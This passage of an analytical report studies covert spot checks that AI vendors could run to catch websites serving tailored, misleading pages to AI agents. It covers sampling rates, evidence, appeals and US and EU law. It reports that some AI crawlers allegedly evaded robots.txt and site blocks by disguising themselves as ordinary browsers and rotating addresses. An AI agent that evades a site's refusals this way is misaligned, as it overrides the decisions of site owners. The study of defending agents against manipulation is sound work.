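The web is a harder case because a checker can't undo what has already happened, and the agent's user may already have booked a room. If 1% of the visits in which a site shows an agent tailored content lead to detection, the site gets through 100 such visits on average before it is caught, whether it tailors every page or one in fifty. A permanent ban stops it there, but a site that can return under another name gets about 100 more each time. If each tailored visit earns 10 cents, those 100 visits earn $10, which may not cover a new domain and the work of moving. At 50 cents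 they earn $50, so an operator who spends $15 on moving makes $35 per name.

Google treats creating new sites to continue a violation as a separate violation, which it calls policy circumvention, and may remove more of the operator's pages. But it first has to recognise that the sites have the same owner.

Another approach is to trust a new name less than an old one. Sarmenta describes a scheme in which the server gives each result a credibility, the probability that it is correct. Credibility rises as the worker passes spot checks and as other workers send matching answers, and the server keeps giving the same work to more workers until it reaches a set threshold. In simulations with 200 workers, a fifth of them saboteurs, the scheme with blacklisting reached one error in a million by doing about three times the work. Majority voting alone would have needed more than 32 times the work. Sarmenta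 reports that a variant that used voting as the spot check got below one in a million without blacklisting, at a little over two and a half times the work.

An agent could treat new sites the same way, by checking their claims against other sources or warning the user until the sites have passed some checks. An operator who abandoned a name would then lose the trust attached to it. However, the scheme works so well partly because different workers can compute the same answer, and an agent can't always confirm a site's claims elsewhere. Several sites may list a camera's weight, but only the hotel decides what it charges for a room tonight. Operators can also buy domains that are already trusted. Google's rules cover people who buy expired domains to exploit their reputation, such as by putting casino content on a former elementary school's site.

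### Proof and appeal

The proof a checker needs depends on how it plans to respond. If its agent just switches to the undeclared copy, one pair of copies is enough, because a mistake does little harm. A public warning requires repeated pairs and a person who has read both versions. For a ban or a fine, the evidence has to hold up if the operator denies it.

The case against BMW was easy to prove because anyone could load the page in a browser, and Google still had cached copies after BMW took its pages down. If a site serves a tailored page only to requests with OpenAI's signature, nobody else can repeat the test. The operator can also remove the page in seconds, so a dispute would be OpenAI's word against the site's.

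A vendor can't use its record of an encrypted connection to prove to others that a site sent a page. The connection proves this to the vendor's browser, but both ends protect the traffic with the same secret keys, so the vendor could have made up a reply that looks genuine. Depositing a digital fingerprint of the file with an outside service as soon as the file arrives proves that nobody altered it later, but not that the site sent it.

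To prove that a site served a tailored page, the vendor needs a witness. It could sign a request and let an independent auditor send it, so that the auditor receives the page directly from the site. Sites that also check the sender's IP address would detect this unless the auditor's request travelled through the vendor's network. Another option is a protocol in which a third party holds part of the connection's secret key, so the vendor can't forge a reply alone.

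Even solid proof that a page was tailored may not show who did it, since hackers also cloak pages on sites they have broken into. Search Engine Journal's *Google's Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard* describes research in which a single comment from an outsider changed what an AI system recommended. A paired fetch can distinguish such a comment from cloaking, because an ordinary comment appears in both copies. If a site was hacked, the vendor should keep its agents away until the owner has repaired it, but has no reason to punish the owner afterwards.

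Google, for example, lets site owners appeal what it calls manual actions, which human reviewers decide on. According to Google's *Manual actions report*, the owner gets a notice that names the type of problem and the pages affected. The owner must fix every affected page, then request a review and describe the fixes. Most reviews take several days or weeks. But the report covers only manual actions, and Google says its algorithms find and remove most spam automatically. Google also offers European sites outside dispute resolution under its rule on sites that lend their reputation to other people's content, but not for cloaking.

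Under this procedure, the owner repairs the site and the sanction ends once Google accepts the repair. That suits a careless owner, but a site that tailors its content deliberately can stop immediately and lose only the days that the review takes. To deter such sites, a checker needs a minimum penalty period that a quick repair doesn't shorten. If it also lets a first offence off with a warning, its scheme resembles Harrington's, in which sites in good standing offend until the inspector catches them.

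Merchants have less protection under OpenAI's feed terms. OpenAI may remove their content at its sole discretion. A merchant who objects must first spend 30 days trying to resolve the dispute, and can then take it to a single arbitrator in San Francisco. The terms cap OpenAI's total liability at $1,000 as far as the law allows, and the loser pays the winner's reasonable expenses. Few small shops would find arbitration worthwhile, even if OpenAI had plainly made a mistake.

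For an appeal to be fair, the site must also see the evidence, but the exact time and address of an undeclared fetch would reveal the disguise, just as a published list of checks would. The vendor could give the operator both copies of the page and an approximate time, and show the exact details to a neutral reviewer. It could also disclose everything and stop using that disguise, which is practical as long as accusations are rare.

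## Whether checkers may fetch without declaring themselves

A site accused on the evidence of an undeclared fetch can accuse the checker in turn, because hiding a bot's identity breaks the web's norms. Corral, Singhal and colleagues list five such norms in *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives*, a Cloudflare post from August 2025. A crawler should identify itself honestly, avoid flooding sites or dodging detection, have a purpose that site owners can look up, use a separate bot for each activity, and obey robots.txt and other limits. An undeclared spot check has to break the first norm and the part of the second about dodging detection, but it can follow the rest.

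### Cloudflare's accusation against Perplexity

Cloudflare's customers had complained that Perplexity, an AI search company, could still describe their pages after they blocked both of its declared crawlers. To test this, Cloudflare's engineers bought several new domains that no search engine had indexed, put up a robots.txt file that barred all bots, and added firewall rules against Perplexity's crawlers. They then asked Perplexity about the sites and got detailed answers about their content.

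According to Corral and colleagues, requests first arrived under Perplexity's own name. When Cloudflare blocked those, others came from addresses outside Perplexity's published ranges, with the User-Agent string of Chrome on a Mac, and the sender switched addresses and networks to get around further blocks. Corral and colleagues counted 3 to 6 million of these undeclared requests a day, compared with 20 to 25 million declared ones. Cloudflare removed Perplexity from its list of verified bots.

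Perplexity's spokesman denied this, calling the post a sales pitch and saying that the bot wasn't Perplexity's. The company then argued that Cloudflare had mistaken traffic from BrowserBase, a cloud-browser service with many customers, for Perplexity's, and that fetching a page because a user has just asked about it isn't crawling. Outsiders can't settle whether Cloudflare misattributed the traffic, because the daily counts depend on its attribution method, which it describes only in general terms. Cloudflare also sells protection against bots. The test with unlisted domains is better evidence, because Perplexity could hardly have learned about those pages from anyone else.

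Corral and colleagues ran the same test on ChatGPT, which read robots.txt and stopped. When they replaced the robots.txt rule with a block page, it stopped again.

Cloudflare's complaint is about what a company does after a site has refused its declared bot. A spot check happens after a site has served a page to the declared agent, and the checker wants to know whether other visitors get the same page. A checker could therefore make it a rule never to send an undeclared request for a page if the site refused the declared one. No published code for checkers seems to contain this rule, but Microsoft's disguised bot followed something close to it by obeying the robots.txt rules that MSNBot had downloaded. The checker loses little by following the rule, since a page the agent never receives can't mislead it.

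Cloudflare's system classed all the undeclared traffic it attributed to Perplexity as automated, and none of it passed the bot challenges. A checker that disguises itself by copying Chrome's User-Agent string may therefore still be detected. The figure may overstate how well Cloudflare detects such traffic, though, because any request that fooled the system wouldn't be in the count.

### What robots.txt and Web Bot Auth say

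*Fetch, Read, Reuse* (Chen, Canini and colleagues, 2026) points out that the robots.txt standard covers crawlers but doesn't mention pages that a program opens at a user's request. Compliance with the standard is voluntary, and vendors treat these visits differently. OpenAI's documentation states that the rules "may not apply" to ChatGPT-User, because a person starts each visit. Anthropic says that its bots respect robots.txt and makes no exception for visits that users start. xAI's documentation doesn't address the question.

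No user asks for a spot check, so it fits the definition of a crawler better than ChatGPT-User does, and a checker should probably obey robots.txt. That file lists rules by bot name, with an asterisk for all other bots, so the checker has to decide which rules apply to a fetch that gives no name. If it followed the asterisk rules, a site that tailors its pages could admit ChatGPT-User, bar all other bots and never be checked. The checker can close this loophole by applying the declared agent's rules to both the declared and undeclared fetches, as Microsoft did.

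The signature scheme in Meunier and Major's draft, commonly called Web Bot Auth, is not yet a standard. A company that signs most of its requests and leaves a few unsigned makes no false statement, because a server can't infer anything from a missing signature. Forging a User-Agent string, however, is a false statement. A check can avoid this by running in real Chrome, which identifies the browser accurately and omits only who is operating it. Site owners who want to know who is visiting them may be unconvinced by this distinction between omitting an identity and falsifying one.

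An older IETF draft on good crawler behaviour recommended, but did not require, that crawlers identify themselves in the User-Agent header. That draft has expired.

### How common undeclared fetching already is

Two studies have traced undeclared requests to particular AI products. In *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens*, researchers built 20 websites about invented people and companies. Each site had ten details, such as a hometown, and the server chose new values for every visitor with a new combination of User-Agent string and network. If a chatbot later gave Alice's hometown as New York, and the server had shown that hometown to only one visitor, the chatbot had probably got its information through that visitor.

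The researchers waited two months and then, in March and April 2026, asked 22 chatbots about the sites. They ignored any link that rested on a single matching detail, since a chatbot might guess one value by chance. Of the 18 chatbots that returned usable details, six (ERNIE, Grok, Kimi, Qwen, Reka and Solar) repeated details the server had given to visitors with ordinary browser strings. Kimi's details had gone to visitors using eight different browser or app names, and the researchers infer that it rotates through a long list of names, possibly to avoid detection. The method doesn't show whether the chatbot's maker sent each request or bought the page from a supplier.

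In one study, 20 websites gave different visitors different facts, and more than half of the 18 chatbots tested repeated details that the server had given to a search engine's crawler. A site that changes its page only for ChatGPT's signature therefore won't reach a chatbot that reads Google's copy. To reach it, the site would have to tailor the page for Googlebot, which Google's cloaking rules already forbid. A spot check would have flagged all 20 of the study's websites, although the researchers were measuring the chatbots and not trying to sway them.

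Between September and November 2026, Chen and colleagues asked the search tools of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI about pages on two websites they ran. Every page address carried a tag for the service they were asking, so they could recognise each service's requests whatever name it used. Each page also contained unguessable codes, which let them check whether the service had read it.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | xAI |
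|---|---|---|---|
| Name in the User-Agent header | ChatGPT-User | Claude-User | Safari or Chrome on a Mac |
| Typical requests per question | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Addresses used | 235 | 47 | 7,774 |
| Networks used | 1 | 2 | about 1,260 |
| Requests for robots.txt | None | Yes | None identified |

xAI used a new address for almost every request. The researchers looked up 100 of its requests by hand and found that 62 came from internet or phone companies and only 38 from hosting providers, so a site couldn't pick them out by blocking data centres. A smaller test agrees with this. PPC Land reports that in December 2025 a researcher at DataDome, which sells bot protection, asked Grok to fetch one page and saw 16 requests from 12 addresses, none of which named xAI or Grok.

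ChatGPT-User never requested robots.txt in these tests, though it had read and followed the file in Cloudflare's test a year earlier. Chen and colleagues' robots.txt allowed every bot, so they didn't directly test whether bots would obey a ban, but a fetcher that never reads the file can't follow it. They warn that behaviour changes quickly (Anthropic changed one of its practices while they were measuring it) and that services may treat established sites differently from two new domains.

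Neither study shows what share of all AI traffic is undeclared, but they do show that sites already receive plenty of it. A small number of checks would therefore hardly change what site owners see. However, an operator who tailors his pages to agents wants to reach Grok's users as much as ChatGPT's. This gives him a reason to get better at guessing which ordinary-looking visitors are agents, and the same skill helps him recognise a check.

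### One fetched copy, many users

Chen and colleagues also found that services often reuse a page fetched for one customer to answer another's question. They used one account to ask about a page, then a second account to ask for a different code on the same page. If the second answer was right and no new request had reached their server, the service had reused its stored copy. The OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI tools did this in every completed trial, while Google's Gemini tool fetched the page again each time. Among the consumer apps, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral's assistant reused pages across separate logins in all three runs.

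OpenAI kept its copies for about half an hour, while Anthropic and xAI gave outdated answers for a day or more after a page changed. All three largely ignored the header a site uses to set how long others may reuse a page.

A site that tailors its pages can therefore reach many people with one successful deception. In the running example, if each copy is used to answer 20 users, the site's gain per fetch rises from 10 cents to $2, and the checker has to pair more than 40% of fetches instead of 2%. The checker still makes only about two checks per 100 answers, so the cost per answer doesn't change. But if each copy is used to answer more than 50 users, even checking every fetch won't deter the site unless the penalty rises too.

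A vendor has to send the undeclared fetch at the same time as the declared one, because the declared copy may be stored and reused later. If the vendor waits until a user asks a question, it may compare today's page with yesterday's copy and accuse an honest shop that has only changed its price.

### Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity

The best-known court case about undeclared agents concerns Perplexity's Comet browser, which has an assistant that can log in to a user's Amazon account and buy things. Amazon alleged that the assistant did this without identifying itself as an AI agent and in breach of Amazon's terms of service, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). Amazon also claimed that the two companies had agreed in 2024 to pause such shopping, and that Perplexity later resumed it with the agent disguised as Chrome,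 according to Engadget's *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot*.

Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US law against hacking, and a similar California law. According to Ticong's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access*, a federal judge barred Perplexity in March 2026 from using its agents on Amazon's protected systems and ordered it to destroy the data it had obtained that way. The Ninth Circuit appeals court suspended the order about a week later, so it never took full effect.

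On 4 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit overturned the order. The court held that Perplexity's users, not Perplexity, had "accessed" Amazon's computers with the agent's help, according to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*. Retail Insight Network's *US court overturns Amazon injunction Perplexity* notes that the judges limited the ruling to the facts before them and set no general rule for AI agents. Later that month Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, as Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI* reports. The ruling concerned only the temporary order, so the lawsuit is unresolved.

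Perplexity's win gives spot checks limited support because the court's reasoning depends on a user directing the agent, and only the company running a spot check directs it. Two designs from earlier sections fit the ruling better. A vendor can compare visits that its agents already make for users, or volunteers can let their own browsers fetch the second copy. Both involve a person outside the company, though a volunteer doesn't choose the page, and a court might find that this matters.

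A check would also be easier to defend than Comet because it opens public pages, whereas Comet went into password-protected accounts. In hiQ v. LinkedIn (2022), the Ninth Circuit thought that the CFAA probably doesn't cover collecting pages anyone can open without logging in. Amazon also had to show a loss of at least $5,000 within a year, which a few extra page views would be unlikely to cause.

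### The law of covert testing

The US case most like a spot check is Sandvig v. Barr (2020). Researchers planned to test job websites for discrimination by creating fake employer and job-seeker accounts, which the sites' terms of service prohibited. Fearing prosecution under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), they asked a federal trial court in Washington to rule on the plan. The court decided that breaking a public website's terms in this way isn't a crime under the CFAA. The decision doesn't bind other courts, but the Supreme Court also read the CFAA narrowly in Van Buren v. United States (2021).

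Even if a covert check isn't a crime, a site can ban automated visits in its terms and sue for breach of contract if it can show that the checker accepted those terms. It can also refuse service. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Private Again*, conclude that current US law presumably lets retailers ban agents, demand proof that a visitor is human, or close accounts they suspect. They think this freedom should have limits, because an agent that hides its user's identity can protect her from discrimination.

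Regulation (EU) 2017/2394, which governs how national consumer authorities cooperate across borders, requires each EU country to let its authorities make test purchases, under a cover identity where necessary, to detect infringements and obtain evidence. Joint actions under the same regulation can lead to fines of 4% of turnover. Opening a public page in an ordinary browser seems a smaller step than buying a product under a false name, though the regulation doesn't mention AI agents or paired fetches.

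The power belongs to the authorities, not to AI companies or university groups. However, the regulation lets countries designate other bodies, such as consumer organisations, to gather information on an authority's instructions. A designated body might be able to run spot checks in Europe with more legal certainty than a vendor, but it would still need the vendor's help with the declared half of the checks.

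### Objections and possible replies

A company that scrapes by stealth could call its disguised crawler a spot check, and a site that sees only a Chrome visitor couldn't tell the difference. The share of undeclared requests gives some indication. If Cloudflare's counts are right, it was between 11% and 23% for Perplexity, compared with 2% to 5% under a modest checking scheme. The rule against following up a refusal separates the two cases better, because a checker that obeys it gets only pages its agent has already received from the site.

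If a vendor catches a site giving its agent a different page, one of the milder responses is to answer the user from the undeclared copy. This would blur the distinction between checking and scraping, because the vendor would be using a page that the site had chosen not to give its agent. The vendor could keep the two separate by warning the user and linking to the public page.

Accrediting the checkers might make such promises believable, but there seems to be no published scheme for accrediting undeclared checks of AI content. The nearest thing on the web is Cloudflare's list of verified bots, which covers only bots that identify themselves. An accredited checker could publish its purpose, maximum rate and a contact address, which would satisfy Cloudflare's rule that site owners should be able to look up what a bot is for. It could keep its network addresses secret, as Let's Encrypt does.

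Accreditation could help a site owner after a suspicious visit if he could ask the accrediting body whether the visit was a check. It wouldn't help during the visit, which must look like anyone else's. The answers could reveal the checker's disguise, as a published list of checks would, so the body should not answer until the checker has stopped using that disguise.

Mukherjee and Chang suggest something similar for anonymous shopping agents, whose providers might have to keep audit trails that only a court could open. They want to make abusive customers traceable, but the idea would also suit a checker, which would log every undeclared fetch and hand over the relevant entries if a site took it to court.

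The extra load is easier to defend. At a 2% checking rate, a site with 1,000 agent visits a day would get 20 more requests. If all 1,000 visits came from xAI's fetcher, which typically sends six requests where others send one, the site would get about 5,000 extra requests from the fetcher itself. Chen and colleagues fetched each of 776 homepages 144 times in a day, once every ten minutes, and compared this to the checks made by services that monitor whether a site is working.

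Advertising is a harder problem than bandwidth. Microsoft's bot inflated advertisers' view counts, and EMARKETER's *AI shopping agents may be harder to shut out of ecommerce sites* reports Amazon's complaint that AI traffic forces it to filter out false views before it charges advertisers. A checker could block the advertisements on pages it opens, as some customers do, but it shouldn't do so every time because the site might then recognise the check more easily. It could also tell each site how many checks it had made over a year, so that the owner could correct the totals without learning which visits were checks.

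The last objection is that covert checks weaken the case for declaring at all. If a vendor admits to disguising some requests, site owners may suspect every browser and show more CAPTCHAs to real people. By contrast, *Towards an Agent-First Web* (Bandara, Gore and colleagues, 2026) argues that an agent acting for a person should have the same access as that person, and in return should state its identity, whom it represents and what it intends in the headers of each request. Sites would then limit how fast agents make requests instead of blocking them.

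That would be a better bargain for site owners, but it would also help dishonest ones choose whom to deceive. A hotel that knows an agent is booking for a business traveller tonight can set a more profitable price than one that knows only that the visitor is ChatGPT. Agents are more likely to accept the bargain if somebody checks what they get in return for declaring themselves. Without checks, an honest agent is safest hiding its identity on every visit, as xAI's fetcher effectively does.

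Mukherjee and Chang argue that a shopper whose agent conceals her identity can't suffer discrimination based on it, but can't prove discrimination either, because nobody can compare her treatment with anyone else's. Agents would have a similar problem if they all looked like ordinary browsers on every visit. A site could still try to guess which visitors were agents and mislead them, and checkers would have no copy served to a declared agent to compare with the public page.

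Companies such as Cloudflare could avoid undeclared fetching. Their networks carry the pages a site sends to agents and to people, so they could compare the two without making a request. Nobody seems to have proposed this method. It would cover only sites that use such a network (Bandara and colleagues put Cloudflare's share at over 16% of global internet traffic), and the company would have to report on its own paying customers.

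## What sampling rate and penalty would suffice

Most of the examples so far have used one invented site, which gains 10 cents from a tailored visit and loses $10 when a checker exposes it. Real sites vary widely in these amounts, so the calculation below uses three sites. All its figures are illustrative.

A large online retailer gains 50 cents when it steers an agent towards a more profitable product, and would lose $100,000 in sales if exposed. An affiliate page, which recommends products and earns a commission when readers buy them, gains $2 and would lose $2,000. A disposable domain, such as a fake shop that will close within weeks, gains $5 and would lose $50, the cost of starting again under another name.

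### The rate each site requires

Under the deterrence condition from the inspection game, the checker must pair more than g / (*d* × F) of declared visits, where *d* is the probability that a check exposes tailoring. If *d* is one half, that means pairing 1 visit in 100,000 at the retailer, 1 in 500 at the affiliate page and 1 in 5 at the disposable domain. The table shows the rates for other values of *d*.

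| Site | Gain | Penalty | d = 0.9 | d = 0.5 | d = 0.1 | d = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retailer | $0.50 | $100,000 | 1 in 180,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 4,000 |
| Affiliate page | $2 | $2,000 | 1 in 900 | 1 in 500 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 20 |
| Disposable domain | $5 | $50 | 1 in 9 | 1 in 5 | no rate is enough | no rate is enough |

The retailer would need 200,000 tailored visits to earn as much as it stands to lose, so the checker can badly misjudge the retailer and still deter it. If the real penalty were only $1,000, checking 1 visit in 1,000 would be enough to deter it. The disposable domain earns back its penalty in ten visits, which leaves the checker almost no room for error.

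Engineers have derived similar thresholds for networks that pay strangers to run AI models on their computers. According to *Proof of Sampling* (2024), everyone in such a network works honestly if the probability of a check exceeds the computing cost saved by cheating, divided by the sum of the reward and the penalty. This leaves out a correction factor. The computing cost is small compared with that sum, so the network needs few checks, and it can also fine cheats.

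A vendor could copy the financial penalty by asking new shops for a refundable deposit. A deposit of $450 would raise the penalty for a disposable domain to $500 and cut the required sampling rate from 1 in 5 to 1 in 50. But honest newcomers would have to pay the deposit too, and many might prefer to go without visits from agents.

### Delay and shared copies

These rates assume that the penalty arrives as soon as a check exposes the site. In practice, somebody has to read both copies and perhaps hear the operator's objection, and the site can go on tailoring in the meantime. Let *L* be the number of extra visits it tailors between detection and sanction. Before detection it tailors 1/(p × d) visits on average, so the checker deters it only when

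g × (1/(p × d) + L) < F.

The table applies this to the affiliate page with *d* at 0.5.

| Visits tailored after detection | Rate needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 500 |
| 500 | 1 in 250 |
| 900 | 1 in 50 |
| 1,000 or more | no rate is enough |

The page earns $2,000 from a thousand extra visits, so it breaks even on those alone, however quickly the checker exposed it. At 100 agent visits a day, a five-day delay doubles the required sampling rate and a ten-day delay makes deterrence impossible. The retailer must tailor content for 200,000 extra visits to break even, which also takes ten days at 20,000 agent visits a day. The disposable domain breaks even after eight extra visits.

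The vendor can avoid most of this problem by switching its agents to the undeclared copy as soon as a check exposes a difference. It can then take weeks to decide on a ban.

Avenhaus and Krieger derive a similar condition for nuclear inspections, which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) says should deter states "by the risk of early detection". In their model, a plant operator who cheats gains in proportion to the time before detection and then faces a fixed sanction. The operator obeys the rules only if the expected time to detection is shorter than the sanction divided by the gain per month.

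Suppose an inspector makes one surprise inspection, at the end of one of the first three quarters of the year, and takes a full inventory at the end of the year. If the surprise inspection never misses a violation, and both sides choose their timing as well as they can, detection takes five and a half months on average, so the sanction must exceed five and a half months of gains. If the surprise inspection misses half of violations, the average rises to eight months. The annual inventory means that nobody can cheat undetected for more than a year. A web checker has no equivalent to that inventory unless people occasionally check all of a site's claims by hand.

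Shared copies multiply the site's gain. With 20 users per copy, as in the earlier example, the required rate rises to 1 in 5,000 for the retailer and 1 in 25 for the affiliate page, and no rate deters the disposable domain. Chen and colleagues point out that a publisher can't tell how many answers one fetch has served, because the header that governs reuse limits only how long a copy lasts. But the vendor can count its own answers, so it can estimate *g* better than an outside auditor and check pages more often if many users rely on them.

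When a check exposes a site, the vendor also has to delete its stored copy of the site's content. Otherwise its agents may repeat the tailored text after the sanction begins, in some cases for a day or more.

### How detection adds up over many checks

A site that serves tailored content on *N* visits gets caught at least once with probability 1 − (1 − p × d)^N. At 1 check in 500, the affiliate page has a 10% chance of being caught within 100 visits, 63% within 1,000 and 95% within 3,000.

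By its thousandth visit, the page has earned $2,000, the same as its penalty, but 37% of such pages would still be uncaught. The same percentage applies to nearly any site checked at its break-even rate, so operators who copy successful competitors would find plenty of uncaught sites to imitate. To cut the uncaught share to 5%, the checker would have to triple the rate, to 1 in 167.

Random checks work much better against sites that tailor often. Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff (2026), in *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party*, calculate this for auditors who sample a private dataset. If each item has a 10% chance of selection, the sample will include at least one of 50 bad items more than 99% of the time, but a single bad item only 10% of the time. Nuclear inspectors have to find that single bad item. In an example from Avenhaus and Krieger, they must check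 84 of 100 sealed casks to have a five-in-six chance of finding one broken seal. A site that tailors one page once, for one journalist, presents the same problem, and checks on 1 visit in 500 will almost never catch it.

Repeated audits help only if each has a fresh chance of finding the problem. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) gives the example of an auditor who examines 8 of a company's 20 data controls and spots 80% of the faults in them. He has a 32% chance of finding a given fault in one audit and 69% over three. But if he doesn't know how to recognise that fault, repeating the audit won't help. Repeated checks of a website won't help either if the site recognises the checker's disguise.

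A checker may also want several exposures before it punishes anyone. If it needs three and checks at a constant rate throughout, every required rate in the first table triples. The checker can avoid this by pairing every visit to a site after the first exposure. With *d* at 0.5, two more exposures take four visits on average. Those visits leave the affiliate page's required rate near 1 in 500 but raise the disposable domain's from 1 in 5 to 1 in 3. The sudden increase in undeclared visits could warn the operator, so pairing every visit works best on busy pages.

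### Dividing a fixed budget

Researchers have rarely studied one inspector with many sites to cover. *Inspection games in a mean field setting* (2015) mentions a model with several inspectors and several inspectees in which adding or removing an inspectee doesn't change what the others should do, because nothing connects them. When an inspector has a fixed number of checks, the sites are connected, because checking one leaves fewer checks for the others.

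Checking every site at the same rate would be the simplest policy, but the rate would be far too high for the retailer or far too low for the disposable domain. Avenhaus and Krieger describe a similar approach at the IAEA. The American statistician Carl Bennett commented that administrators there were "looking for a technical solution of a political problem" when they wanted to use one technical measure, the probability of detection, for states with different incentives.

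*Audit Games* (Blocki, Christin and colleagues, 2013) offers a way to choose unequal rates. Its main example is a hospital that wants to stop an employee from looking at patients' records without good reason. The hospital can audit only one target, such as a particular record access, and announces the probability of auditing each. The employee knows these probabilities and picks the target that benefits him most. The hospital also sets the punishment, which harms the hospital whether or not it catches the employee, because heavy fines create a fearful workplace and reduce productivity.

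They show that in the best solution, the hospital either doesn't audit a target or audits it just enough that the employee would gain no more there than at his preferred target. Suppose a shop could tailor one of three pages for agents, and a checker can check one page and always catches a tailored one. The shop gains $6 from a false price, $3 from edited reviews and $1 from an exaggerated company history. If the checker catches the page, the agent discards it, and the shop gains nothing and pays the penalty. The table shows how often the checker should check each page.

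| Penalty | Price page | Reviews | Company history | Shop's average gain from tailoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 67% | 33% | 0% | $2.00 |
| $4 | 55% | 35% | 10% | $0.52 |
| $6 | 50% | 33% | 14% | $0 |

With no penalty, the checker ignores the company history, because the shop can do better elsewhere. With a $6 penalty, the checker makes all three pages unprofitable and has about 2% of its checks left over. If it divided its checks equally, it would need a $12 penalty to get the same result.

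Heavy punishment also hurts the vendor, which loses sources and has to handle appeals. Blocki and colleagues find that when the inspector can deter every violation, it should choose the smallest punishment that does so, which is about $5.80 in this example. In harder cases, results may get worse as the punishment rises and then improve again, so a vendor that raised its penalties step by step and stopped at the first bad result could miss a better level.

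In that model, one opponent attacks one target, whereas on the web thousands of site operators decide independently. The checker therefore has to inspect each site just often enough to pass that site's break-even point, and any further checks there are wasted.

Suppose a vendor's agents make 10 million declared visits a month, of which 8 million go to retailers, 1.9 million to affiliate pages and 100,000 to disposable domains. The table compares uniform and risk-weighted checking when *d* is 0.5. The numbers shown are break-even points, so the checker needs slightly more.

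| Plan | Checks a month | Which sites it deters |
|---|---|---|
| Same rate everywhere, 1 in 500 | 20,000 | Retailers and affiliate pages |
| Same rate everywhere, 1 in 5 | 2,000,000 | All |
| Weighted, no checks on disposable domains | 3,880 | Retailers and affiliate pages |
| Weighted, all sites | 23,880 | All |

At one cent a check, the weighted plan for all sites costs $239 a month and the uniform plan costs $20,000. Neither amount is large for an AI company, but the checks also have to look like visits from customers. If volunteers each allow five fetches a day, the weighted plan needs about 160 people and the uniform plan more than 13,000.

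If the vendor can run only 10,000 checks, it should use the first 3,880 on the retailers and affiliate pages. The remaining 6,120 would cover 6% of visits to disposable domains, too few to deter their operators. Those checks would still limit the harm, because they would expose each site after 33 visits on average.

A serious weakness of weighting is that the checker may put a site in the wrong group. A fake shop that passed for an established retailer would face 1 check in 100,000 visits and could earn $1 million on average before anyone caught it. At 1 in 500 it would earn $5,000. The checker should base its groups on facts that are hard to fake, such as years of trading and records of completed orders, and keep a minimum rate for everyone. A minimum of 1 in 500, with extra checks to bring suspected disposable domains up to 1 in 5, would take 39,800 checks a month. That is about two thirds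 more than pure weighting, but seems worth the extra $159.

The weighting would cause more false flags for honest newcomers. At the 0.9% error rate used earlier, a new shop with 1,000 agent visits a year would get 200 checks and about two false flags. A retailer with a million visits would get ten checks a year and a false flag about once in 11 years. Manual review matters most for small new shops, which are also the least able to dispute a flag.

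### When nobody sees the checks

At a rate of 1 in 100,000, the vendor in the example makes 80 checks a month across all its retailers. If 1% of retail visits were tailored, it would expose a retailer about once every two and a half months. It would expose nobody if no retailer tailored its pages, and an outsider couldn't tell whether the checks had deterred tailoring or the vendor had stopped checking.

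A retailer's doubt that the checks happen has the same effect as a lower chance of detection. A retailer that sees a 50% chance that the vendor is checking will be deterred only if the announced rate is at least 1 in 50,000. If it sees a 5% chance, the announced rate must be at least 1 in 5,000. Even that rate involves few checks, so the vendor should probably check retailers much more often than the basic calculation requires.

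Lukyanov (2025), in *Audit Silence and the Capacity Trap*, models how such doubt grows. A firm doesn't know whether its inspector can audit it regularly or lacks capacity and can manage only a low, fixed rate. Each period without an audit makes the firm more inclined to believe that the inspector lacks capacity. Under certain conditions on payoffs and beliefs, the firm starts breaking the rules after a long enough run without audits, even if the inspector is trying as hard as it can. An audit that finds nothing can reverse this, because it shows that the inspector is able to audit.

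In the model, the firm notices every audit, including the clean ones, and Lukyanov stresses that a list of enforcement findings would not give it the same information. A vendor should therefore publish the total number of checks as well as its sanctions. A monthly total for each group of sites, with the number of exposures and successful appeals, would give operators this information without revealing any particular fetch.

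Lukyanov also compares inspectors with the same average audit rate at the start. When the low-capacity inspector's rate is higher and the able inspector's best rate is correspondingly lower, the firm continues to expect more auditing during a long silence. A vendor would probably do better to promise a modest rate it can keep in a bad month than a high one it might have to abandon. The theory doesn't predict how soon a real operator would stop believing in the checks, and Lukyanov warns that this can take a very long silence when both sides are patient.

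Published totals are only useful if people believe them. Karamuk and colleagues describe a protocol that could help, although they designed it for private datasets such as the secret questions in AI benchmarks. The vendor would turn the record of each check into a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the record, and register the whole list of hashes with several independent servers. A few seconds later, a public network would publish an unpredictable random number that determines which records the vendor must show an auditor. The auditor could then compare those records with the logs of the sites concerned.

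A vendor that could draw several samples would show the best one, so the order of the steps matters. Karamuk and colleagues calculate that if 10 of 1,000 records are bad, a 10% sample misses all of them 35% of the time. A vendor that secretly draws five samples and publishes the most flattering one escapes detection 88% of the time. The protocol prevents this by fixing each audit's name in advance and letting a server register only one list under that name.

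The protocol proves that the auditor saw a fair sample of the list, but not that the list was complete. A vendor could leave out a check that embarrassed a large advertiser. The vendor also shouldn't use the public random number to choose which visits to check as they happen, because a site might then identify the checks. The random number should select past records for the auditor, and only after the vendor has stopped using the disguises those records reveal.

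### Who pays for the checks

Several vendors send agents to the same sites, and a check by one can protect the others' users. Suppose an extra check costs its vendor one cent and prevents three cents of harm, spread evenly over the users of five vendors. Only 0.6 cents of that benefit goes to the vendor's own users, so it won't make the check unless it also cares about its rivals' users. If all five vendors reason this way, they will check too little.

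This free-rider problem is worst at sites that treat all agents alike, as King's script does. A site might single out a vendor that never checks, which gives each vendor a reason to do some checking, but not necessarily enough to deter sites that tailor content for all agents.

Vendors could agree to pool their results and act on them together, as in the earlier example of two vendors. With five equal vendors, each would need a sampling rate of 1 in 500 at the affiliate page instead of 1 in 100.

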